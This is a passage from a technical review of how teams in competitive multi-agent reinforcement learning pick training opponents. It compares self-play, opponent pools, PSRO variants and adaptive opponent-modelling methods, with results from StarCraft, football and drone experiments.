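Li and colleagues came closest. Teams trained only against a script also did worst in their SC2BA experiments, and their platform includes 3m and 3s5z and runs the same version of StarCraft II. However, they had no population of teams that learn together, because the nine opponents in their mixed training (eight trained teams and the built-in script) were all frozen. They left training with a pool of opponents that all keep learning to future work because it would be complicated. In their other form of training, a team played one learning opponent, which could use a different method, so this training included self-play but was not limited to it.

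Li and colleagues also set different training lengths, with 10 million steps against a learning opponent and 2 million against the frozen pool. If the teams in the final test were trained for these lengths, training against the frozen pool gave almost as good a result in a fifth of the steps.

During training, win rates climbed steadily against the frozen pool but fluctuated against a learning opponent, because each side kept adjusting to the other. Leroy and colleagues would have met the same instability in self-play and population training, where a team's win rate may rise because its opponent is getting worse.

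Li and colleagues also tested whether training against the pool helps a team beat the script. They used QMIX and a policy-gradient method called DOP on four maps, and on three of these the pool-trained teams found winning strategies sooner than teams trained only against the script. On 8m, the script-trained teams ended with a 100% win rate and the pool-trained teams with a slightly lower one. But the script was one of the nine opponents in the pool, so the pool-trained teams had trained against it too. Leroy and colleagues' population teams never trained against their script, and on 3m they did worse against it than teams that had.

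One could therefore add the script to a learning population, as Leroy and colleagues proposed. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) uses this arrangement for a game in which players place bombs on a grid. Its population has three players that follow fixed rules and five that learn. The rule-based players stay in the population so that the learners don't forget how to beat them. The learners start as copies of an agent that has already practised the game, so they avoid the slow early phase in which untrained teams rarely meet. If a learner wins less than 45% of its games within the population, the system replaces it with a copy of another learner. This makes the selection step part of training, but it probably also makes the population less varied, since each replacement removes one strategy and duplicates another.

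Evidence from a contest between single agents suggests that forgetting is a problem for self-play. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated drones against each other, one pursuing and one evading, and measured how much of the time the pursuer kept the evader in view. They compared self-play with two kinds of training against frozen earlier opponents, giving each role the same number of samples. Self-play had the best average result in both roles against learned opponents. But it produced the worst evaders against a scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% and 5.3% for evaders trained against earlier opponents.

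The self-play evaders first got better at avoiding the script, then worse. The script kept them in view 9.5% of the time at the start of self-play and 4.0% after 2,000 updates, but more than 9.5% by the end of training. The pursuers also got worse against an earlier opponent. Tang and colleagues saved the evader from the 10,000th update and tested pursuers from different stages against it. In one run, the pursuer from that same stage kept it in view 73% of the time and the final pursuer only 54%. In the other run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. With only two runs and no teammates, this is indirect evidence about teams, but it does show that a self-play agent can keep up with its current opponent while losing the ability to handle an earlier one.

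## Which opponents should a team meet in training?

In self-play and in a learning population of five, the training process determines the opponents. Researchers can also choose the opponents themselves, for example by writing several scripts or saving old versions of the team. Teams overfit to a single opponent, and more variety seems likely to reduce this, but it also makes learning harder, even with as few as two opponents.

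### Mixing two simple opponents

Deng and colleagues ran the smallest test of this kind on 10m_vs_11m. They replaced the standard script with two simpler rules: one makes the enemy marines shoot at the nearest target, and the other at the weakest. In a third version, the enemy picks one of the two rules at random. QMIX and MAPPO teams trained for 2 million steps on each version, with five random seeds.

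Both methods won all or nearly all of their battles against either rule alone. Against the mixture, QMIX won 36.9% and MAPPO 39.4%, even though the test opponents were the same ones the teams had met in training.

As in the replays described earlier, a wounded marine should fall back against the first rule and step forward against the second. Deng and colleagues point out that a team facing the mixture needs time during the battle to work out which rule applies.

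Having to identify the opponent can't explain the whole drop, though. A team that always fought as if the enemy shot the nearest unit would win nearly every battle in which that was true. Those are about half of the battles, so the team would win about 50% overall even if it lost all the others. This assumes that the enemy keeps one rule for a whole battle, as it does in the full SMAC-HARD benchmark. Both methods ended well below 50%, so they would have done better against the mixture by training on only one half of it.

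A likely cause is averaging. If falling back is worth 1.0 against one rule and 0.2 against the other, and stepping forward is worth the reverse, a marine's network that can't tell the rules apart will be trained towards a value of 0.6 for both actions. Small errors then determine what the marine does, and its teammates may settle on the opposite plan. The estimated values are loosely consistent with this explanation. After 2 million steps, the average action value was 1.03 against the nearest-unit rule, 0.76 against the weakest-unit rule and 0.58 against the mixture. Deng and colleagues interpret the low value for the mixture as a more conservative estimate, but the team may simply have been losing more often.

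Longer training may recover some of the performance lost to varied opponents. QMIX reached the 68% reported earlier for this map after 10 million steps against the full benchmark's mixed scripts. The comparison is rough because the scripts were different, but it suggests that variety partly delays learning rather than limiting how well the team can eventually perform.

### Drawing opponents from a pool

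Using past versions of a team as opponents takes less work than writing scripts. The training program periodically saves a copy of the team's networks and never changes it. Before each battle, the program draws an opponent from this pool of copies.

In fictitious self-play, every saved version of the team is equally likely to be chosen as the opponent. The name comes from fictitious play, an older game theory procedure in which each player keeps responding to the average of the other's past behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium. Fictitious self-play also discourages the cycling that affects plain self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that still faces all three moves equally often has little reason to forget how to beat any of them.

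Drawing uniformly wastes practice, because after long training most of the pool consists of early versions that the team beats easily. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore draws hard opponents more often. If the team currently wins a share w of its battles against a saved opponent, that opponent gets the weight

weight = (1 − w)ᵖ

and the program draws opponents in proportion to their weights. The power p controls how strongly the training concentrates on the hardest ones.

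If a team wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its battles against three saved opponents, their weights with p = 2 are (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The weights add up to 0.90, so the team spends about 1%, 28% and 71% of its practice on the respective opponents. The table compares this rule with others.

| Weight | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
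| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − w | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − w)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| w(1 − w) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

A team learns little from an opponent it never beats, yet the weight (1 − w)², where w is the team's win rate against an opponent, gives such an opponent the largest share of matches. The weight w(1 − w) avoids this because it is zero for opponents that always lose or always win. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for teams that start from scratch, so that they first meet opponents of about their own level, and uses 1 − w for more experienced teams. Another safeguard is to give every opponent a minimum share of matches. Tang and colleagues, who trained the pursuing and evading drones, drew a tenth of the opponents uniformly.

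A pool of a team's past versions can expose only weaknesses that the team itself once learned to exploit. League training adds agents trained to find new ones. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that beat professional players at the full game of StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents trained partly against themselves and partly against a prioritised pool. The league also trained exploiters, some of which played only against the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter doesn't have to be good in general. Once it finds a tactic that works, a frozen copy joins the pool, and the main agents have to learn to counter that tactic. However, AlphaStar did not have to coordinate separate teammates, because a single controller commanded the whole army.

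### Solving for the right mixture

Prioritised sampling is a rule of thumb, whereas policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates the mixture of opponents. The "oracle" is any procedure that finds a best response, and in practice it is reinforcement learning. PSRO starts with one random policy and repeats four steps.

1. Play the saved policies against each other and write the average results into a payoff table.
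2. Solve the table as if it were a small one-shot game. The solution is a mixture of the saved policies that no single policy in the pool can beat.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 1. If the new policy gains nothing against the mixture, stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with only rock. The best response is paper, which joins the pool. The mixture is then 100% paper, because paper always beats rock, and the best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the mixture is a third of each. The loop ends there because no strategy beats that mixture on average.

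As Xu and colleagues point out, fictitious play is the same loop with a simpler step 2, which gives every saved policy equal weight. In the example, the second mixture is half rock and half paper. Paper earns 0.5 against it on average and scissors earns 0, so the new policy is paper again, and scissors is not added until a later round. Solving the table can save rounds, but each round still requires training a new policy, which takes by far the most computation in a video game. PSRO may also need very many rounds. In some games it has to add every possible deterministic policy before it reaches an equilibrium.

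The gain in step 4 also estimates how exploitable the current mixture is, without extra computation. If training fails to find a strong counter-strategy, however, the estimate will be too low.

### The trap that only teams can fall into

PSRO is practical for teams because it freezes the opponents in step 3, which leaves a purely cooperative problem of the kind QMIX can handle. In self-play, the opponent keeps changing, and each agent may also treat its teammates as part of the environment. Training can then settle on behaviour that no agent can improve by changing alone, even though the team would do better if all its agents changed together.

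Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each agent secretly chooses 0 or 1. If both teammates choose 0, the team plays rock. If both choose 1, it plays scissors. If they differ, it plays paper.

Suppose all four agents start by choosing at random. Each team then plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, so scissors is the best reply. An agent with a random teammate scores an average of +1/8 by choosing 1 and −1/8 by choosing 0, so every agent learns to choose 1 more often. If all four agents choose 0 with the same probability q, the average score from choosing 1 is always higher by 1 − 3q(1 − q), which is at least 1/4 for every q. Self-play therefore leads both teams to play scissors every time.

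At that point, an agent that switches to 0 on its own turns its team's move into paper, which loses to scissors. If both teammates switched, they would play rock and win every time. Xu and colleagues call a point where no agent can gain by changing alone a local Nash equilibrium, and a point where no team can gain even by changing all its agents at once a global Nash equilibrium. In this game, the global equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. Two agents who randomize independently can't do that, since no value of q makes both q² and (1 − q)² equal to a third. A pool of team policies solves this problem too, because the team can randomly draw one policy before each game and have both agents follow it.

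Training against a frozen opponent can get a team out of the trap, depending on the policy the team starts with. Suppose the opponent always plays scissors and the agent's teammate chooses 0 with probability q. Choosing 0 earns 2q − 1 on average and choosing 1 earns −q, so 0 is better whenever q is more than 1/3. A new team that chooses at random has q = 1/2, so it learns to play rock. A team that continues from its earlier training has q near 0 and stays with scissors. This is why PSRO has to train each new team policy from scratch, even though starting from the previous one would take much less computation.

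When Xu and colleagues ran the game, both self-play and fictitious self-play converged to scissors. PSRO circled the global equilibrium and approached it slowly. A version of PSRO that didn't restart its policies also ended up at scissors.

Xu and colleagues also proved a general result, using a game between two teams of N agents where each agent plays 0 or 1. A team whose agents all play 0 beats every other team. Between any two other teams, the one with more agents playing 1 wins. For a broad family of self-play methods, the probability that a randomly initialised team ever finds the all-0 solution shrinks exponentially as N grows. Training against a fixed opponent leads to that solution from strictly more initialisations. They designed the game to be a trap, so the theorem isn't evidence of how common such traps are in StarCraft. The theorem covers agents that each learn from their own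 action values. QMIX instead learns a joint value, but its monotonic mixing network can't represent the rewards against a scissors team (+1 if both agents switch, −1 if one does, 0 if neither does), so it may well have the same difficulty.

Xu and colleagues found this trap in MAgent Battle, a grid game in which three agents fight three others. Each agent has 10 hit points and loses 2 per hit. Teams trained by self-play learned to stand at the edge of the map and strike toward the enemy without advancing. An agent that advanced alone would face three enemies, so no agent would gain by going first, although a joint attack could have won.

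### Training the whole team's response

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) applies the PSRO loop to whole teams. In each round, each team uses MAPPO to learn a joint best response to the other's current mixture. The goal is a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device (TMECor), where the device is a shared coin. McAleer and colleagues proved that Team-PSRO converges to this equilibrium as the learned responses approach true best responses.

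That condition is hard to meet. On 10m_vs_11m, QMIX and MAPPO fell far short of a best response to a mixture of only two opponents, and a PSRO pool soon contains more than two. No one knows how fast such loops converge in general, either. In experiments, an exact version of Team-PSRO converged in two small games, Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. The version with neural networks beat self-play in Google Research Football, a football simulator.

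A saved team policy consists of one policy per agent, so McAleer and colleagues also combined agents from different training rounds into new teams. With ten saved policies for a team of two, this gives 100 possible pairs without further training, and solving the payoff table shows which are useful. This variant outperformed plain Team-PSRO. It suits small teams best, because ten saved policies for a team of ten would give ten billion combinations.

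*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) argues that using PSRO directly is infeasible for large teams because the search space grows exponentially with the number of players. It proposes a variant, H-PSRO, for teams whose members differ. The project's website reports results against teams that follow a single policy. Team-PSRO won 95% of matches against a MAPPO team, but only 10% against a HAPPO team and 20% against a transformer-based MAT team. H-PSRO won 100%, 85% and 59%, respectively. So a pool with a convergence guarantee can still lose to one well-trained team when training is finite.

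In *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024), teammates update their policies one after another during each best response, with a guarantee that the team's reward never falls. This makes training more stable, but it doesn't get a team out of always playing scissors, because the first agent to switch lowers the team's reward.

Fictitious cross-play, the method of Xu and colleagues, tries to avoid starting over each round by training a main team and counter-teams side by side. The main team is never reset. It plays against itself in 20% of its battles and otherwise against a pool of its own past versions and all the counter-teams. A counter-team starts from scratch or from an early, unfinished version, and trains only against frozen past versions of the main team. Like an AlphaStar exploiter, it can therefore find a joint attack that the main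 team has missed, which the main team then has to deal with.

In the four-agent rock-paper-scissors game, this reached the global equilibrium quickly, even counting the steps spent on counter-teams. In MAgent Battle, Xu and colleagues rated the teams by Elo and trained new teams to exploit them. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Exploitability (lower is better) | Elo rating |
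|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.7 | 782 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.2 | 1627 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 24.6 | 1495 |
| PSRO, solved mixture | 22.5 | 1544 |
| Fictitious cross-play | 10.6 | 1832 |

Both versions of PSRO did slightly worse here than fictitious self-play, which has no guarantee for teams. Xu and colleagues report that the PSRO teams tended to overfit to one way of attacking, because training against a fixed pool rewards any strategy that beats that pool. Even fictitious cross-play remained exploitable. Its teams learned to wait and then attack together, and against a passive opponent they sometimes waited until the game ended in a draw. The exploitability figures are lower bounds, since a better-trained exploiter might have gained more.

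In full football matches with eleven players a side, a team trained with fictitious cross-play won over 94% of its games against the simulator's hard built-in opponent and against Tikick, a system that learned partly from recorded games. It outscored each of them by at least 2.7 goals per game on average. It had not trained against the built-in opponents. Teams that trained directly against them won by an average of 12.8 goals at the easy level, 5.5 at medium and 3.2 at hard. Fictitious cross-play came close to the medium and hard figures, so specialising added little against the stronger opponents.

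### Learned opponents in StarCraft

None of these team methods has been fully tested in the small StarCraft battles that most of the other evidence comes from. The closest tests are the SC2BA experiments of Li and colleagues, in which teams trained against a pool of nine frozen opponents learned, in most cases, to beat the built-in script sooner than teams trained only against that script.

This is surprising because only one of the nine opponents was the script used for testing, so a pool-trained team faced it for only about 220,000 of its 2 million training steps. But skills such as focus fire work against all nine, so practice against the other eight was still useful. On 8m, the pool-trained teams finished slightly below the script-trained ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between varied training and a single test opponent.

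The pool was much easier to learn from than the two targeting rules on 10m_vs_11m, probably because its members were less opposed to one another. All eight learned opponents were first trained against the same script, so broadly the same response may have worked against all of them. The pool became a serious obstacle when the enemy also had more units. On 5m_vs_6m, no method won more than half of its battles against the pool.

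In matches against script-trained teams, the teams that had practised against a single learning opponent did slightly better than those that had practised against a pool of opponents. This is weak evidence that a single learning opponent is better practice, because the two groups never played each other and the first group may have had five times as much training.

Li and colleagues attribute their results to varied behaviour, which they measured by recording the joint actions from 100 battles and looking for separate clusters. But this kind of variety needn't make a team harder to beat, since ten ways of approaching the enemy may add nothing if they all lose to the same ambush. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a pool can become more diverse by the usual measures without getting closer to an equilibrium.

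It is more useful to compare opponents by their results. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) has candidate opponents play a tournament against a fixed set of rivals and records which rivals each candidate finds harder or easier to play. Two candidates count as different if they rank the rivals differently, however similar they look. In Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders, choosing training opponents this way gave better and more varied players than choosing them by behaviour. The method is evolutionary and doesn't use reinforcement learning, and the tournaments take extra games. It would still clearly separate the two targeting rules on 10m_vs_11m, which may look almost the same at the start of a battle, because a tactic that does well against one does badly against the other.

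### When old opponents slow a team down

Training against old opponents leaves fewer games for training against current ones. Patwa (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, using a card game for four players, each playing for itself. Training lasted only 320,000 games, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. One set of players trained against their current selves, another against saved earlier versions, and a third only against a hand-written opponent called Smart. In the test, each learned player faced three copies of Smart, so a 25% win rate would be an even result.

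| Training opponent | Policy-gradient player (PPO) | Value-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Saved versions | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Current self-play also did best against two weaker test opponents, with both learning methods. Patwa attributes this to saved versions repeating mistakes that the player has already learned to punish, while the current version exposes the player's remaining weaknesses. Training only against Smart did worse even in games against Smart, perhaps because a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations. That might also be why the SC2BA teams discovered winning strategies sooner when they trained against more than the script.

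These results are suggestive at best. Each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, so chance alone could produce a three-point gap. The amount of training data may also matter. In self-play, the learner occupies all four seats and learns from each, but against Smart it occupies only one, so the same number of games gives it roughly a quarter of the examples. The comparison with saved versions has the same problem if the saved versions filled the other three seats.

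Tang and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their two-drone comparison by matching the samples. The methods with frozen opponents needed twice as many simulated arenas, because only one side of each battle was learning. Self-play had the best average result. Among the pool methods, prioritised sampling produced better pursuers than uniform sampling, and it beat every other method against some evaders. Against evaders that had trained on a uniform history, the prioritised pursuers kept their target in view 77% of the time, compared with 70% for uniform sampling and 68% for self-play.

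A third experiment points the other way. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three simulated drones with nets to catch a fourth. Their prioritised sampling used the weight (1 − w)², but replaced w with a score that also reflected how quickly the pursuers caught the evader and which side crashed. They tested every pairing of pursuers and evaders in 10,000 episodes.

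| Pursuers trained by | Caught the self-play evader | Caught the prioritised-sampling evader |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Self-play | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritised sampling | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pursuers trained by prioritised sampling caught the self-play evader far more often than the pursuers trained by self-play did, even though they had never met it. Of the three experiments, this is the only one with a cooperating team, and only the pursuers had teammates.

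A larger training budget may explain the difference from the card game, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two drone experiments, since Gavin and Bronz trained each side for 5 billion steps and Tang and colleagues gave each role about 3.9 billion samples. A more promising explanation is how often the learner met a recent opponent. Gavin and Bronz reserved half of all episodes for the latest version of the other side and used the prioritised pool for the rest, while the pool methods of Tang and colleagues drew every opponent from the saved history. Fictitious cross-play also reserves a fixed 20% of battles for the current team. Keeping the newest opponent in the mixture would preserve much of the speed of self-play, and the old opponents would then be needed only to prevent forgetting. Nobody has yet varied the newest opponent's share in a contest between two teams while holding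 everything else fixed.

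## Can a team recognise its opponent during a match and adjust?

A team can use its experience against training opponents in two ways. It can learn a single compromise strategy that does well on average and play it against everyone, or it can work out during the match what kind of opponent it faces and switch to a response that suits that opponent. Researchers call the second kind of policy adaptive.

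Any team with recurrent memory could adapt in principle, but QMIX teams, which have it, still did badly against the mixture of the nearest-unit and weakest-unit rules on 10m_vs_11m. The reward for winning seems to be a weak signal for learning how to adapt, so several methods train teams directly to recognise their opponent.

### How much a few shots reveal

Suppose an enemy's rule is to shoot either our nearest unit or our weakest one, and it follows that rule 80% of the time and shoots the other unit 20% of the time. Each shot a marine sees then multiplies the odds in favour of the matching rule by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If both rules were equally likely at the start, two shots at the nearest unit make the odds 16 to 1, so the marine can be 94% sure that the enemy's rule is to shoot the nearest.

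Many shots don't show whether the enemy is targeting the nearest marine or the weakest, though. At the start all marines have full hit points, so none is the weakest, and the first one to take damage is often also the nearest. The two rules pick different targets only if the wounded marine steps back. If the enemy keeps shooting at it, the enemy is following the weakest-unit rule. A team may therefore have to make moves just to find out which opponent it is fighting, and it has little time to do so, because three marines firing together kill a target in three volleys.

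### Learning to read the opponent

Agents can't see what their opponents observe during a match, but a simulator can supply those observations during training. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) uses this information in a method called LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), which controls a single agent and learns a model of all the others.

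LIAM has two networks besides the policy. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the agent's own observations and past actions, and at each step it outputs an embedding z, which is a short list of numbers. The decoder takes z and tries to reconstruct what the other agents observe at that step and which actions they choose. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

loss = average over steps of [ (predicted observation − true observation)² − log(probability given to the true action) ]

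The last term adds about 0.1 to the loss if the decoder gave the true action a probability of 0.9, and about 1.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.2. The decoder can do well only if z contains information about how the other agents are behaving, and the encoder can get this information only from the agent's own history. The policy receives z along with the current observation. After training, LIAM discards the decoder, so the agent no longer needs the other agents' data.

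Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three small games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. They compared it with an agent that had only recurrent memory, and with an ideal agent that could see the others' observations and actions during play. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to the ideal agent's. Another agent learned to identify which of the ten policies it was facing. In one game, it did almost as well as LIAM with ten policies but much worse than LIAM with 100.

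In the game most like a team contest, LIAM controlled a prey that had to escape from ten different teams of three predators. LIAM predicted the predators' actions less accurately than in the easiest game, because the prey often couldn't see them.

In another game, an agent gathers information on purpose. Each of two agents has to go to the landmark of its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. In one episode, the LIAM agent mistook its colour for blue at step 7 and headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and watching how its partner reacted, and it corrected its course after the tenth step, though a mistake that long could lose a firefight.

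The ten test policies in these experiments were also the training policies, so the results show that an agent can tell familiar policies apart. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) added unseen opponents and varied what the embedding has to predict. LIAM's targets, the opponents' current actions and observations, worked well in a simplified poker game whose hands last two or three steps, but less well in pursuit and food-gathering games. Predicting a future state worked well in the food-gathering game, but it worked worse than having no opponent model in one version of the pursuit game, where the agent sees only part of the arena.

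The paper's own method, MIX, trains four encoders to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. It learns how much weight to give each encoder. MIX matched or beat the other methods in nearly every test, and the gaps between methods generally grew as the opponents became more varied. All the methods did worse against unseen opponents. The agent without an opponent model also had no memory, so some of the apparent benefit of modelling opponents may come from memory.

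All of these experiments control one agent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues leave teams to future work, because each teammate would have its own model of the opponent and the models would have to agree.

### Rewarding moves that steer the opponent

Kim and colleagues tested adaptation in team battles. Their 63 enemy scripts differ in whether the enemy shoots, whom it attacks (the closest, the weakest or a random unit), whether it sticks with a target, where it moves (to the centre, towards the team or at random), and a separate targeting choice with three options. The enemy shoots in 54 of the scripts and doesn't in the other 9. A configuration combines a script with one of three starting distances. Teams trained on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and then faced 3, 5 or 10 others. The experiments used five SMAX maps, and the enemy has more units on all of them. Kim and colleagues trained eight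 teams per map and method for 10 million steps.

LEICA, a method that adds four components to MAPPO, rewards a team for influencing how its opponent reacts. For example, an enemy that always shoots the nearest unit will shoot whichever marine the team puts in front.

1. It splits the state in the way described earlier. The direct part contains the team's positions, its weapon cooldowns (the time until a unit can shoot again) and the enemy's hit points. The response part contains the enemy's positions and cooldowns, and the team's own hit points. LEICA can find such a split by itself early in training, by learning to predict the next state and checking which predictions change when one agent takes a different action.
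2. Each agent's encoder turns its own history into two embeddings. One helps to predict the direct part of the state and the other helps to predict the response.
3. LEICA gives each number in the direct part a weight. The weight is high if a small change in that number would strongly affect the predicted response one step later, or the team's estimated return. Influence on the response counts for most early in training, and the return counts for more later on.
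4. Each agent earns a small bonus for changing highly weighted numbers more than it usually does.

The bonus is

bonus = 0.03 × Σⱼ wⱼ × (size of the change in number j − average size of that change under the agent's current policy)

Suppose a marine's position has a weight of 0.5 and an enemy's hit points a weight of 0.2. The marine steps sideways by 1 unit instead of shooting. Its average action would have moved it 0.4 units and done 0.25 units of damage. The bonus is 0.03 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.0075. The formula uses only the size of a change, so stepping towards the enemy earns as much as stepping the same distance away. The marine has to learn which direction is better from the ordinary reward.

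The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the five maps. "MAPPO with context" adds an encoder to MAPPO that infers the opponent type from each agent's history. M3DDPG and M3PPO train for the worst case.

| Method | Seen, all sizes | Unseen, all sizes | Unseen, 3 training configurations | Unseen, 10 | Unseen, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 58.1 | 33.9 | 61.5 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| MAPPO | 61.0 | 34.5 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
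| MAPPO with context | 64.4 | 40.1 | 75.2 | 27.0 | 18.2 |
| M3DDPG | 12.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| M3PPO | 40.1 | 15.3 | 34.5 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| LEICA | 78.2 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 55.1 | 33.9 |

LEICA beat every other method in the table, and its lead was statistically significant at each size. The lead is least certain with 30 training configurations, where LEICA beat QMIX by about 10 points against unseen opponents, with a 95% interval of −5 to 25 after allowing for variation between maps. When Kim and colleagues split the state by hand, LEICA's win rate in that test rose from 33.9% to 45.9%.

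### Why recognition alone added little

The context encoder raised MAPPO's win rate by only 3.4 points against seen opponents and 5.6 points against unseen ones, partly because plain MAPPO already had recurrent memory. The encoder therefore made an existing ability easier to learn.

In a test with 10 training configurations, plain MAPPO won 19.7% of its battles against unseen opponents. LEICA without the bonus, which still infers the opponent's type, won 28.1%, and the full method with the hand-made split won 56.5%. Recognition therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the gain. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team can know which opponent it faces without knowing which of its own moves will change what that opponent does.

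A theoretical result by Mahajan and colleagues suggests that a team can recognise its opponent and still lack a good response to it. They studied teams whose members have hidden abilities, but a hidden opponent type poses a similar problem. Under their assumptions, misjudging an ability causes a loss at most proportional to the error. A new combination of abilities can also cause a loss, even for a policy that knows the abilities exactly and uses the best response to the nearest combination in training. Their bound on this loss is proportional to the distance between the two combinations. Better recognition can reduce the first loss but not the second. The bounds are too loose to predict win rates, since both contain a factor of about 200 when the discount factor is 0.99.

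Teams also need more accurate recognition than single players do. Take the invented plans A and B, each of which suits one of the two targeting rules, with an even mix of opponents. A single player that picks the right plan with probability p wins 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) of its battles. This beats the 0.6 it would get by always playing A as soon as p is above 0.5. Now suppose that two teammates each identify the opponent separately, and that mismatched plans win only 0.2. If both are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they win

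0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.0625 × 0.3 = 0.6

So two teammates who are each right about the opponent three times out of four do no better than if they had agreed beforehand to ignore it. Real teammates see some of the same events, so their errors will partly coincide, which helps them coordinate. But LEICA's agents each infer the context separately, and nothing in the method makes their inferences agree.

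It is also unclear how much of LEICA's gain comes from adapting. It beat MAPPO by 17 points against opponents both had trained against, and it matched or beat the other methods in standard battles with a single script, where there is no opponent type to recognise. The bonus may instead make it easier to learn good positioning against any opponent. But rewarding influence is not enough by itself. LAIES, an earlier method that adds an influence bonus to QMIX, won 21.5% of matches against unseen opponents, compared with 33.9% for plain QMIX.

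### Training for the worst case

A team could also train for the worst case instead of trying to recognise its opponent. During training, M3DDPG (2019) searches for the changes in actions that would most reduce the estimated return, and teaches the policy to do well despite them. Kim and colleagues added the same idea to MAPPO to create M3PPO, and tuned the strength of these changes for both M3DDPG and M3PPO.

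M3PPO won 15.3% of its battles against unseen opponents, less than half of MAPPO's 34.5%. M3DDPG did much worse than M3PPO, but it builds on a different learning method whose ordinary version was not in the comparison, so its result is weak evidence about worst-case training. One likely reason M3PPO did poorly is that altered actions are a poor substitute for a different opponent strategy. A team that can cope with a bad action at any moment has not necessarily learned to deal with an enemy that consistently chases its weakest unit.

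The experiment is also an incomplete test of the worst-case goal, because the table gives only averages. In the invented example, the cautious plan C has a lower average than A or B but the best worst case. Likewise, M3PPO might have done better against its hardest opponent than MAPPO did against its own, although an average of 1.8% against unseen opponents in the middle test leaves little room for that.

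### One response per opponent or one strategy for all

Rafieioskouei and colleagues directly compared adaptive and fixed strategies. Their method, SLICR, starts from a formal statement of the goal, which is either to find a response to each opponent strategy or to find one strategy that succeeds against them all.

The version with a response per opponent infers an embedding from each agent's own history, much as LIAM does, and also learns to predict the opponents' next five actions. The version with one strategy for all has no embedding and uses only the agents' local information. Both versions get their reward from the formal goal instead of the benchmark's usual points. Another network, called a shield, detects opponents that act purely at random and removes battles against them from the training data.

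The table gives medians over ten training runs. The StarCraft figures are win rates in percent and the football figures are goals in 100 attempts.

| Task | Response per opponent, seen | Response per opponent, unseen | One strategy, seen | One strategy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99 | 89 | 96 | 87 |
| 2s3z | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 100 | 86 | 98 | 87 |
| Football, all defenders behind | 47 | 37 | 12 | 14 |
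| Football, two defenders in front | 40 | 44 | 24 | 12 |

In StarCraft, adapting made almost no difference, and on 3s_vs_3z the single strategy was a point ahead against unseen opponents. In football, the adaptive version scored 1.7 to 3.9 times as many goals. But the football task has one attacker against five defenders and a goalkeeper, so the attacker has no teammates to agree with. The adaptive network also had nearly twice as many parameters (630,000 compared with 334,000), and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of adapting.

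Rafieioskouei and colleagues also compared SLICR with LIAM. The largest gap was on the map 3s_vs_3z, where SLICR won about 90% of its battles against unseen opponents and LIAM rarely won. Recognising opponents can't explain this gap, since SLICR's single strategy did just as well as its adaptive version. Much of the gap probably comes from the reward. When the adaptive version trained with the usual points instead of the formal goal, its win rate against unseen opponents on this map was up to 35 percentage points lower.

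### How new the unseen opponents were

SLICR's StarCraft opponents were mostly frozen learned teams. On 3m and 3s_vs_3z, it trained against teams that had learned with VDN and QMIX, and the unseen opponents were five teams that had learned with QTRAN. All three methods build a joint value from individual utilities, so teams trained with them may well fight in similar ways. On 2s3z, three of the five training opponents were the game's built-in AI at level 8, and three of the five unseen opponents were the same AI at level 10. The *SMAClite* test suggests that the level may make little difference, and SLICR's adaptive version won 98% against both the training and the unseen opponents.

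The best evidence that these opponents were similar is that a single strategy beat 96% to 98% of the seen ones and 87% to 92% of the unseen ones. No single strategy could do that if the opponents required conflicting responses, as the two targeting rules on 10m_vs_11m do. The football opponents were more varied. The training teams defended close to their own goal, defended further forward or pressed the ball, and some of the unseen teams guarded zones, which no training team did.

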